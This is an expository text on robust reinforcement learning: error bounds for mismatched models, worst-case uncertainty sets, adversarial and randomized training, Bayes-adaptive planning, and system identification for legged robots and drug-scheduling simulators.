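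Other learning agents are a similar case. For one robot in a warehouse, the other robots are part of the dynamics, which change whenever those robots update their policies. An engineer who models the whole fleet as one system would treat the same updates as ordinary learning, not as a shift in the dynamics. Records of how another robot behaved last week cannot remove the error in predicting how it behaves today, although records of how it learns might help predict its next policy.

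Data offer the least protection against a deliberate adversary. An agent can estimate the distribution of random pushes, but an adversary can choose each push to suit the agent's current situation. In one of Gu and colleagues' set-ups, the adversary is a language model that receives the task description, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to see. Past attacks set no limit on the next one, so the designer has to assume a limit. Tessler and colleagues do this in two ways. In one, the adversary takes over the action with a fixed probability at each step, which resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the other, it adds a perturbation to every action, which resembles a continuous force.

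### How small errors grow

To see how much a slightly wrong model can matter, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within d of the true one in *total variation* distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

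Fix a policy, and write V for its value under the true dynamics P and V̂ for its value under the model P̂. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where the sums run over next states. In the first sum, the model has put at most d of the probability in the wrong place, and moving probability from the best state to the worst costs at most 1/(1 − γ) per unit. The first term is therefore at most γd/(1 − γ). Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The second term is an average of such gaps, multiplied by γ, so it is at most γΔ. Hence

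Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which rearranges to Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. The bound contains two factors of 1/(1 − γ), one because the model can err at each of the roughly one hundred steps that count, and the other because each error can affect all later reward. With γ = 0.9 and the same d, the bound is 0.09 out of a maximum of 10.

This result is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the worst case, and they derive the exact one:

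1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

With the same numbers, this bound is 9.0, and the fast gait reaches it. The gait's value is 100 under a model built from data with no falls and 91.0 on the real floor with good grip, although the fall probabilities differ by only 0.001 per step. The simpler formula gives 9.9 because it adds new misplaced probability at every step, as though a robot that had already fallen could fall again. For large errors, the simpler formula becomes meaningless. The fast gait's fall probability differs by 0.049 between the good floor and the slick one, which gives a bound of 485 on the value error, even though the scale ends at 100. The actual difference is 74.

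Even the exact formula gives only a worst-case bound. It assumes that the model errs by the full d in every state that matters, always in the same harmful direction, and that each error has the largest possible effect on the return. The slow gait has the same value on both floors, so confusing them causes no error in its predicted value. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) reflects this by replacing the largest error with an average over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model. Aljalbout and colleagues make a related distinction between the reality gap, which is the difference between simulator and world, and the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's return. The reality gap can be large even when the performance gap is small. Saleh went further in 2023 and trained a model for a small maze with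 moving rewards without requiring its output to resemble real experience. Agents that learned from it did at least as well as agents with an accurate model.

The bound can also understate the loss from model error, because it compares the performance of a single policy in the model and in the real environment. A designer usually picks the policy that performs best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's performance and underestimate the best policy's.

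Errors in predicted states can grow much faster than errors in values. When a model takes its own output as its next input, each error carries over into the following prediction. If the dynamics multiply any discrepancy by at most L per step and each step adds a new error of at most ε, then the total after H steps is at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With a new error of 1 cm per step and L = 1.1, this bound is more than 11 metres after 50 steps. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 cm, because the dynamics shrink old errors at every step. This is one reason many planners, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, look only a few steps ahead in a learned model.

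### The mirrored camera

A deployed agent sees only the effects of these causes, and the effects can mislead. Wibowo and colleagues give a small example in which an agent starts on the left or the right and its camera shows which. Originally, 70% of starts are on the left and the image is accurate. The shift cuts that share to 30% and also flips the image, so that each side looks like the other. The camera therefore still shows the left in 70% of starts.

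| True side | Camera image | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right | "Right" | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | "Left" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left | "Right" | 0 | 0.3 |

The initial state and the observation have both changed, and every row of the table is different. But the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so someone who collected a million first images from each period would find no difference.

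The agent can detect the change by acting. Suppose the agent is a robot in a room with a wall on each side, and it sees "left" and steps to the right. Before the shift, the image would switch to "right". After the shift, the robot is already on the right when it sees "left", so the wall stops it and the image doesn't change.

After one step, the robot can tell that something is different, but not what. Suppose the camera and starting positions are unchanged, but the motors are wired backwards. The robot sees "left", really is on the left, tries to step right, pushes into the left-hand wall and still sees "left". In a symmetrical room, no sequence of commands and images can distinguish this from the mirrored camera, because the two cases are reflections of each other. The difference still matters if the robot sees "left" and needs to reach a charger on the left-hand side. With a mirrored camera,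 it is on the right and should command a step to the left. With reversed motors, it is already at the charger, and the same command would move it away.

A charging current would settle the question because it depends on the robot's actual position. Finding the source of a shift generally requires a measurement that responds differently to each candidate, and Wibowo and colleagues leave open when an agent's own data can provide one. Engineers with access to the machine can also send identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and compare the responses, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends. It also stresses finding the source before changing anything, because recalibration will fix a delayed command, but a deformation that the simulator leaves out requires a better model.

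### Does action noise belong to the policy or the dynamics?

Researchers also disagree about how to classify causes that they know perfectly well. Suppose that a motor sometimes executes a different action from the one the policy chose. Let C(ã | a) be the probability that it executes ã when the choice was a. Barsainyan and colleagues fold the fault into the dynamics:

p_new(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) p(s′ | s, ã),

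where the sum runs over the actions ã. Wibowo and colleagues do the same with random noise on actions, on the grounds that a stands for the action before the noise. Elsewhere, though, they define the policy's factor as the distribution of the *executed* action, which would put the noise on the policy's side. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) takes that second view and treats the agent's real behaviour as an unknown policy close to the intended one. Gu and colleagues avoid the choice by giving disturbed actions a category of their own, and Aljalbout and colleagues likewise treat actuation as a separate gap.

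Vision raises the same difficulty. In the taxonomy, a repainted room is a change of initial state, a moving lamp is a change of dynamics, and only a moved camera is a change of observation. Someone who works on image recognition might reasonably classify all three as changes of observation.

Jiang's paper explains that no experiment will settle this because the boundary between agent and environment is a subjective choice, and an algorithm that receives the same numbers behaves the same wherever a theorist draws it. However, the choice can change the guarantees. In Jiang's example, two equally likely situations pay 1 and 0, there is only one action, and the learner's only available predictor gives 0.5 for both. The standard bound guarantees a value of just −0.5 if the situations count as distinct states, but 0.5 if they count as one state with a random reward. The agent earns 0.5 on average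 under either description.

The choice also affects what a robust policy has to guard against. A motor that substitutes another action with probability 0.001 changes the dynamics by at most 0.001 in total variation, so the bound of 9.9 applies to it. But the set of all dynamics within that distance includes many that no motor fault could produce, such as a floor that gives way under a robot standing still. A policy designed to be robust to the whole set may earn less reward because it protects against these too.

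## Fixed policies that plan for the worst case

A designer who must choose one policy before knowing the true dynamics can look for the policy with the highest robust value. Checking every policy is infeasible even in small problems. In the summer-school tutorial *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Petrik (2019) describes a farmer who counts pests on a scale from 0 to 50 and then picks one of four pesticides or none. The farmer has roughly 10³⁵ fixed deterministic policies, and each would need its own search for the worst dynamics. Planners avoid checking each policy by working one step at a time.

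### The robust Bellman equation

For known dynamics, the value of the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The value of a state is what the best action earns now, plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to. The value iteration algorithm starts with arbitrary values, uses this rule to compute new ones from them, and repeats. Each such update of a state is a *backup*. A sweep over all the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it to 1% of its original size.

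A *robust Markov decision process* has an uncertainty set in place of a single dynamics. Let U(s, a) contain every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Theorists often treat the minimum as the move of an opponent called nature, who sees the state and the action and then picks p. Kim and Sreenath (2026) explain in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that value iteration still works, as in the ordinary case, because each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ. They also explain that some deterministic fixed policy is still optimal, because memory doesn't help against an opponent who can choose again at every step.

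Consider a backup at a state with two actions, ignoring the immediate reward and the discount. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.2, so its nominal value is 8. The safe action has known dynamics and is worth 7.5. A planner that trusts the nominal model therefore chooses the risky action. Now let the uncertainty set contain every distribution over the two states within 0.1 of the nominal one in total variation. The worst of these moves 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the risky action's value to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robust planner chooses the safe action. At radius d, the risky action's worst-case value is 10(0.8 − d), so the robust planner switches to the safe action once d exceeds 0.05.

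The penalty is the radius times the gap in value between the best and worst next states. Robust planning therefore penalizes uncertainty only when those states differ in value. If both of the risky action's next states were worth 8, the action would have the same value at any radius.

With more than two next states, the worst distribution shifts probability to the worst state, first from the best state and then from the next best. An algorithm that uses this pattern needs little more than a sorted list of values. In an inventory problem with 200 states and actions, Petrik reports 0.04 seconds for an ordinary update, 1.1 minutes for a robust update with a general-purpose solver, and 0.6 seconds for a robust update with the specialized algorithm.

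Many recent papers measure distance from the nominal distribution p̂ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ). The worst distribution in a KL set is found by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−ηV(s′)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, with η just large enough to reach the edge of the set. In the example, a KL radius of 0.028 lowers the risky action's worst-case value to 7, and the preferred action switches to the safe one at a radius of 0.0074.

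The choice of distance matters most for events that the nominal model rules out. The KL divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p̂, so a KL set excludes every such p, however large its radius. A robot whose model comes from a thousand steps without a fall could plan against the worst case in a KL set and still ignore falling. A total-variation set allows for falls, but also for physically impossible events, unless the designer excludes them.

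### Building the set

Designers who learn their model from data can take the radius from a statistical bound. Suppose they have seen n outcomes of an action that has S possible next states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities add up to at most

√( (2/n) log(2^S / δ) ),

which is twice the total-variation radius. For the risky action above, with S = 2 and δ = 0.2, the radius comes down to 0.05 after about 600 observations. Until then, a planner that relies on this bound will play safe, even if the risky action succeeds in exactly 80% of trials.

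Bounds of this kind are loose. In an example of Petrik's, an action has paid 10 four times, paid 5 six times and lost 1 once, an average of 6.3. At 80% confidence, the bound gives a total-variation radius of about 0.4, and the worst distribution within that radius averages only 2.1. A direct Bayesian calculation puts the average above 5.8 with the same confidence. The gap is large because the set has to allow for all errors in the estimated probabilities, including harmless ones, whereas the direct calculation considers only how low the average could be. However, a tighter bound is more likely to fail when the data look better than the truth. The true probabilities in the example are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the true average is 5.3, which is below the Bayesian bound.

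The designer has to use judgement to choose the margin for effects that a simulator leaves out. Petrik's simulated pest-control problem shows how much money a bad guess can lose. The table gives the return, in dollars, of three policies under three sizes of worst-case error. The size is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

| Error the policy plans for | Return with no error | Return with error 0.05 | Return with error 0.4 |
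|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,850 | −6,725 | −60,171 |
| 0.05 | 7,408 | −25 | −46,256 |
| 0.4 | −622 | −2,485 | −31,613 |

Planning for an error of 0.05 reduces the nominal return by 16% but avoids a loss of $6,700 if an error of that size occurs. Planning for an error of 0.4 makes a profitable farm lose money, and it does worse than the policy that plans for 0.05 even when the error is 0.05.

The shape of the set can matter as much as its size. The earlier robot with two gaits had a set of two floors, and its slow gait fell once in a thousand steps on both. A designer might instead put a total-variation radius of 0.049 around each gait's nominal outcomes. The worst case for the fast gait is then still the slick floor, with a value of 16.8. But the same radius also lets the slow gait fall with probability 0.05, which neither floor would cause, and its value drops from 45.5 to 8.4. The robust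 choice is now the fast gait, because the uniform radius does not account for the slow gait's low risk of falling on both floors.

### What rectangularity buys and what it costs

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only under rectangularity, the assumption that the transition probabilities in one part of the model can vary independently of those in another. Without any such structure, even computing or approximating the robust value of a given policy is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, proves that the rectangular uncertainty sets are exactly those for which a robust Bellman equation holds whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

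A policy that plans for the worst case in each state separately can guard against combinations of bad outcomes that never occur together. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who has some idea of the opponent's style and prepares for the worst reply in every position separately. Some of those positions could not arise in the same game, so the player prepares for a combination of replies that no opponent could make.

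For example, suppose a drone has to fly to a farm and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each leg takes 5 minutes with the wind and 15 against it, so the round trip takes 20 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular uncertainty set allows the wind direction to differ between the two legs, so the worst case is a headwind both ways and a 30-minute trip. A policy that plans for this case would keep a drone with 25 minutes of battery on the ground, even though the drone could always complete the trip.

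Weaker forms of the assumption remove some of this caution and keep the computation manageable. In an s-rectangular set, nature has one budget of error for each state and must divide it among the actions before the agent chooses one. Randomizing then helps the agent because nature has to spread its budget. In the pest problem, with a budget of 0.05 for each state, the best policy guarantees a return of $3,942. The policy that was optimal under full rectangularity guarantees only −$27, because it always uses the same pesticide at a given pest level and nature can use the whole budget on that pesticide. In an r-rectangular set, a few shared factors make up the dynamics and nature alters each factor separately, so one cause can have consistent effects in many states.

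### Learning robust policies from samples

A table of values doesn't work for the Half-Cheetah, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The agent can also usually draw samples from its simulator but not read off the probabilities. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, adapted Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from sampled transitions. Their version computes the usual target from the next state the simulator produced, then worsens it by the largest loss the uncertainty set permits. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the algorithm uses a simplified set that may include impossible values, such as negative probabilities. The convergence proof requires γ(1 + β) < 1, where β measures how far the set extends beyond the possible values, so at γ = 0.99, β can be only about 0.01.

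The problem is harder when the agent must learn from the nominal world alone. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that the agent may rarely or never see the transitions that matter most in the worst case. For example, a robot on a floor with good grip gets few chances to learn what happens after a slip. They prove that their algorithm's total shortfall in robust value grows more slowly than the number of episodes, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. The proof assumes that every next state possible in the worst case is also possible under the nominal dynamics. Without that assumption, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially.

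Most practical methods optimize something easier than the exact worst case. The method closest to the theory replaces nature with a second neural network. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, this network learns to apply forces that lower the agent's return while the agent learns to withstand them. The agent optimizes its return against the strongest opponent that training has found so far, which may be weaker than the strongest possible one. Training can also fail to converge because each network keeps adapting to the other. Much recent work tries to make this training more stable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports more stable training than four other methods on four simulated control tasks, with five runs of each, and better scores against an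 adversary trained on the finished policy.

Some of the theory applies again if the adversary can only change the agent's actions. Tessler and colleagues prove that if the adversary has a fixed probability of replacing each action, the problem is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, and some deterministic policy is optimal. If the adversary instead adds a perturbation to every action, the best policy may need to randomize.

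Another group of methods samples complete simulators. Domain randomization, the most common, maximizes the *average* return:

J(π) = average over ξ of J(π, ξ),

where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review, call the resulting policies robust in the sense that they work for a whole set of environments. But an average can hide a disaster. Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators. One gait earns 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, and another earns 80 in all ten. Domain randomization prefers the first gait, at 90 to 80, while a worst-case planner prefers the second.

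Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, chose an objective between the two, the *conditional value at risk*. At level ε, this is the average return over the worst fraction ε of the simulators. With ε = 1 it is the plain average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the two gaits, a level of 0.2 gives 50 for the first and 80 for the second, and the two tie at 0.5. The algorithm is short:

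1. Draw a batch of simulators and run the current policy once in each.
2. Find the return that marks off the worst fraction ε of the runs.
3. Update the policy using only the runs below that mark, and repeat.

Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used every run for the first few rounds. Because step 1 runs each simulator only once, a bad result can come from a hard simulator or from bad luck in an easy one, and the algorithm trains the policy on both without distinguishing them. In a simulated one-legged hopper, training with ε = 0.1 on a range of torso masses produced a policy that coped with almost every mass tested and lost almost no performance at any of them.

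Muratore and colleagues stress that the details of the randomization matter and that papers rarely discuss them. Some parameters are irrelevant, like the mass of an ideal rolling ball, while others, like the terrain under a walking robot, are essential. The work needed to estimate the average grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so designers do well to start with few. Most draw the parameters once per episode, because changing them at every step can create artefacts. For example, if the cubes in a stack suddenly change size, they overlap or separate. Kim and Sreenath point out that drawing once per episode makes the disturbance weaker than in a rectangular set, where the dynamics can change at every step. A steady wind drawn once per flight, for instance, would never oppose the drone on both legs of its flight. Drawing once per episode is arguably also more realistic, since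 a robot's mass seldom changes between steps.

### Pessimism about a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a recorded dataset and cannot try actions out, so it cannot discover that it has overestimated an unfamiliar one. Most algorithms therefore penalize unfamiliar actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to worst-case planning. The uncertainty set contains every model that agrees with the data, and the agent maximizes its return under the worst of them. The algorithms differ in which set they use and how strictly they enforce the worst case.

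In this setting, worst-case planning is hard to defend against the charge of needless caution. Ni and colleagues consider a gambling machine with two arms, where the dataset records only the first, which pays out half the time. The data are consistent with the second arm never paying, so a worst-case planner plays the first arm all 100 times, even if the second would pay almost every time. In their experiment, an agent that averaged over the plausible models briefly tried the second arm and then kept to whichever was better. It did slightly worse than the worst-case planner when the second arm was bad, and much better when it was good.

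Ni and colleagues then tested an algorithm built on averaging, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions, on 33 standard datasets. Overall it did about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms, and it set new records on seven of the datasets. On the realistic tasks it did best where the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. This fits the example of the two arms, since pessimism keeps the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset, which does little harm if the data come from an expert but more if they come from a poor policy.

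### What caution costs

How much return a robust policy gives up when the nominal model turns out to be right is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let π₀ be the best policy for the nominal dynamics and π_r the policy with the highest robust value, and suppose the nominal dynamics belong to the set. Under the nominal dynamics, π_r earns at least its robust value, which is at least as high as that of π₀. Hence

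V_nom(π₀) − V_nom(π_r) ≤ V_nom(π₀) − V_rob(π₀).

In other words, the return that the robust policy gives up in the nominal model is never more than the nominal policy could lose in the worst case. In the example with the risky and safe actions, at a radius of 0.1, the robust policy gives up 0.5 and the nominal policy could lose 1. For KL sets, Kim and Sreenath show that this possible loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the radius. The inequality is reassuring only if the set is sensible, because an oversized set raises the bound by including losses that could never happen.

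Recent experiments suggest that the cost can be far below this ceiling. Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), uses the KL worst case in two ways. It tilts the probabilities of next states towards bad outcomes with the exponential weights described earlier, and a network predicts how strong the tilt should be. It also trains on a collection of simulators and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly, within a second KL limit. Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The altered conditions had a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random forces with twice the range.

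| Method | What it optimizes | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error in altered conditions (cm) | Crashes in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (PPO) | Return in the nominal simulator | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | Average over simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | Average over the worst fraction | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL | Return against a learned opponent | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
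| RAPO | Approximate worst case within KL limits | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

In training conditions, RAPO's error was only 0.1 cm higher than that of ordinary training, while EPOpt's was 1.6 cm higher. The accuracy lost by planning for the worst case therefore seems to depend on the method, even on a single task. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were. The crash rates are based on 20 flights, and a policy with a true crash rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all of them.

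Another experiment separately scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor strength of a simulated two-legged walker from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. Training covered only the range from 0.8 to 1.2. RAPO performed similarly to ordinary training within that range and better than all four other methods outside it. It needs more computation per step because it runs many simulators.

The strongest recent evidence comes from a study of when to give a drug for advanced prostate cancer, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that sensitive cells survive and hold back the resistant ones. Under an existing rule, doctors stop the drug when a blood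 marker falls to half its original level and restart it when the marker returns to the original level. Xie and colleagues used a simulator fitted to the records of 32 patients to train policies that decide each month whether to treat. A policy's score is the number of months, up to 65, before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size.

The uncertain parameters are how strongly the two kinds of cell compete and how fast they grow. Xie and colleagues drew 32 variants of these parameters around the estimated values. Each month, an adversary picks the variant with probability ρ, called the radius, and otherwise the simulator picks one at random. The robust policy in the table was trained at ρ = 0.25, and each policy with ρ above zero faced an adversary trained against it. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated patients.

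| | Nominal model | Random variants (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the nominal model | 50.35 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
| Robust policy | 48.77 | 53.31 | 46.57 | 23.26 |
| Existing rule | 29.58 | 19.04 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 16.11 | 15.68 | 12.72 |

The robust policy did 1.58 months worse than the nominally trained policy in the nominal model, a loss of about 3%, but 7.45 months better when the adversary controlled a quarter of the months. At ρ = 0.25, the nominally trained policy left 12.2% of patients more than three months worse off than continuous treatment would have, compared with 1.3% for the robust policy. The results were similar with 32 new variants drawn from the same distribution.

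It is less clear that planning for the worst case explains the robust policy's advantage, which was just as large with random variants and no adversary. Policies trained at ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 scored within a tenth of a month of the robust policy at ρ = 0.25. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on random variants alone, a form of domain randomization, so most of the gain may come from variety in training. More pessimism in training did help when the adversary had full control. The policy trained at ρ = 0.5 then reached 25.08 months, compared with 23.38 for the one trained at ρ = 0.1.

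These policies also adapt to each patient. They are recurrent networks that use the patient's whole history of marker levels and treatments, so they can adjust treatment to the likely type of tumour. A policy that used only the latest reading might sacrifice more performance for the same protection. All the evidence comes from a simulator whose test variants resemble those used in training, so it provides little evidence about how the policies would handle a tumour that develops a new form of resistance.

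Even in the same simulator, the loss in performance is not small for every kind of uncertainty. When Xie and colleagues trained a policy to cope with errors of up to about 20% in the blood marker, it scored 45.94 months with accurate readings, 4.4 months less than the nominally trained policy. A clinic with accurate tests would therefore lose nearly a tenth of the benefit and gain nothing. The training was worthwhile if the readings really were that noisy, since the policy then scored 44.49 months and the nominally trained one 32.96.

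Planning for the worst case sacrifices little performance when a single policy is close to the best for every dynamics in the set, as seems to be the case for altered tumour growth. No such fixed policy exists for the dry or icy floor, where even the shuffle loses 40% of the possible score. A better algorithm for the robust problem would find the same shuffle, and a smaller uncertainty set would help only if the designer could rule out one of the floors in advance.

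## Policies that infer the dynamics they face

A robot that can see its score needs only one step on the dry or icy floor to find out which gait to use. Real evidence is rarely so clear, because a foot can slip on a dry floor and grip on an icy one. A policy that infers the dynamics has to combine many weak signs, and it may have to give up reward to collect them. The effort is worthwhile only if the dynamics then stay the same for long enough.

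### Planning over beliefs

Suppose the robot can no longer see its score as it walks, but can take a test step with a slip sensor. The sensor reports a slip with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.2 on a dry floor. If the robot's belief in ice starts at 0.5, Bayes' rule puts it after one slip at

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

and after a second slip at

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.941.

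Each slip multiplies the odds of ice by four, and each test without a slip divides them by four, so one of each returns the belief to 0.5.

To decide when a test is worth taking, a planner can treat the belief as part of the state. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the pair of physical state s and belief b a hyper-state. The decision problem over these pairs is the *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, and its Bellman equation is

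V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ].

Here p(s′ | s, a, b) is the average of the candidate dynamics, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees s′. A policy that solves this equation is *Bayes-optimal*. It is adaptive in the original problem, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that it needs no memory beyond the current hyper-state.

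The equation gives the exact value of information. In the earlier example, the fast gait scores 1 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, the ice gait does the reverse, and the shuffle scores 0.6 on both. Suppose that a test step scores nothing and that only test steps give the robot information about the floor. With ten steps left and a belief of 0.5, shuffling throughout earns 6 points. A single test leaves the robot 80% sure of one floor or the other, so the matching gait earns an average of 0.8 on each of the nine remaining steps, or 7.2 points. The test gives up the 0.6 points from one shuffle step but adds 1.8 over the other nine. With only three steps left, testing would earn an average of 1.6 points, less than the 1.8 from shuffling. A second test is worth taking only if more than twelve steps remain after the first.

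Information that cannot change the robot's choice has no value. If the robot starts out 95% sure that the floor is dry, one slip lowers this only to 83%, and the fast gait is still the best choice. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains more generally that a Bayes-optimal agent values knowledge only for the future reward it brings. Such an agent may therefore choose not to find out which dynamics it faces. With ten steps left, this robot would take the fast gait without testing, and would score nothing if the floor turned out to be icy. Bayes-optimality guarantees the best average reward under the starting belief, but it does not protect against the worst case.

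Exact planning is easy here because the belief depends only on the number of tests with a slip minus the number without. In general, each combination of action and outcome leads to a different belief, so the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten states and five actions, a plan that looks ten steps ahead can have 50¹⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁷.

Planners can sample possible futures instead of examining them all. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) draws one complete set of dynamics from the agent's belief, simulates a run as if those dynamics were true, and repeats this many times to estimate the reward from each course of action. Its choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of samples grows. Another method, which takes less computation, is to plan as if the current belief will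 not change and add a reward bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, using a bonus proportional to 1/n after n tries brings this method within a chosen margin of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. In some environments, however, this version never finds the policy that is best for the true dynamics.

A legged robot has dozens of unknown quantities and must choose an action up to a hundred times a second. This leaves little time for search, so its engineers do most of the work beforehand.

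### Measuring the robot before deployment

System identification separates learning about the dynamics from acting on what was learned. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, applied it to a four-legged robot with a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its own weight:

1. Run the real robot with existing policies and record its states and commands.
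2. Guess many sets of parameters at once. For each set, start the simulator from a recorded state, replay the recorded commands and measure how far the simulated motion drifts from the real one. Draw new guesses near the best ones and repeat.
3. Use the fitted simulator to find commands whose resulting motion would change most if the parameters were slightly different. Run those commands on the robot and fit again.
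4. Train a policy in the refitted simulator, with modest randomization around the estimates.

The parameters were the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's body, and the point at which each type of motor stops delivering all the torque the controller commands. Step 3 addresses a problem seen earlier, when a robot kept to its slow gait and learned nothing about the floor. Gentle walking never reaches the motors' limits, so recordings of it are consistent with almost any limit. The commands chosen in step 3 produced faster motion and more bounding gaits, which require high torque.

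The table gives the errors on the real robot, as multiples of the error of a policy trained with modest randomization and no fitting.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a set velocity | Following a set tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting, modest randomization | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No fitting, wide randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Fitted to the first recordings | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
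| Refitted after the chosen motions | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wide randomization worsened performance on three of the four tasks, while measuring the robot improved it on all four. On the tilt task, the first recordings hardly helped but recordings of chosen motions did, which shows that the choice of motion matters.

This procedure produces a fixed policy, so if the load fell off, the engineers would have to record, fit and train again. Fitting also cannot supply an equation that the simulator lacks, and it can badly misestimate even a parameter that the simulator includes. For a comparison in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a walking robot's added mass and ground friction to motion recorded on a simulated slippery floor. The true friction coefficient was 0.25, but the estimate was 0.89, and a policy trained with that estimate failed on every stretch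 of walking in the test.

### Fine-tuning inside learned dynamics

Dai and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. Such a network can represent effects that nobody wrote an equation for. They tried it on a 19 kg robot with two legs and small pointed feet. It had to walk with 15 kg on its torso, and separately on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The original policy had trained with at most 3 kg of extra load and friction no lower than 0.4. The procedure has four phases:

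1. Train the policy and the network together in an ordinary simulator.
2. Put the real robot in the new conditions and record about 30 minutes of motion, using 20 different policies.
3. Continue training the network on those recordings.
4. Continue training the policy on runs that the network generates, with no further use of the robot.

The original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on the oil. After fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. The success rate with the load is a rough estimate, since a policy that succeeds half the time would succeed in at least four of five trials in 19% of such tests. However, the improvement from zero is hard to attribute to chance.

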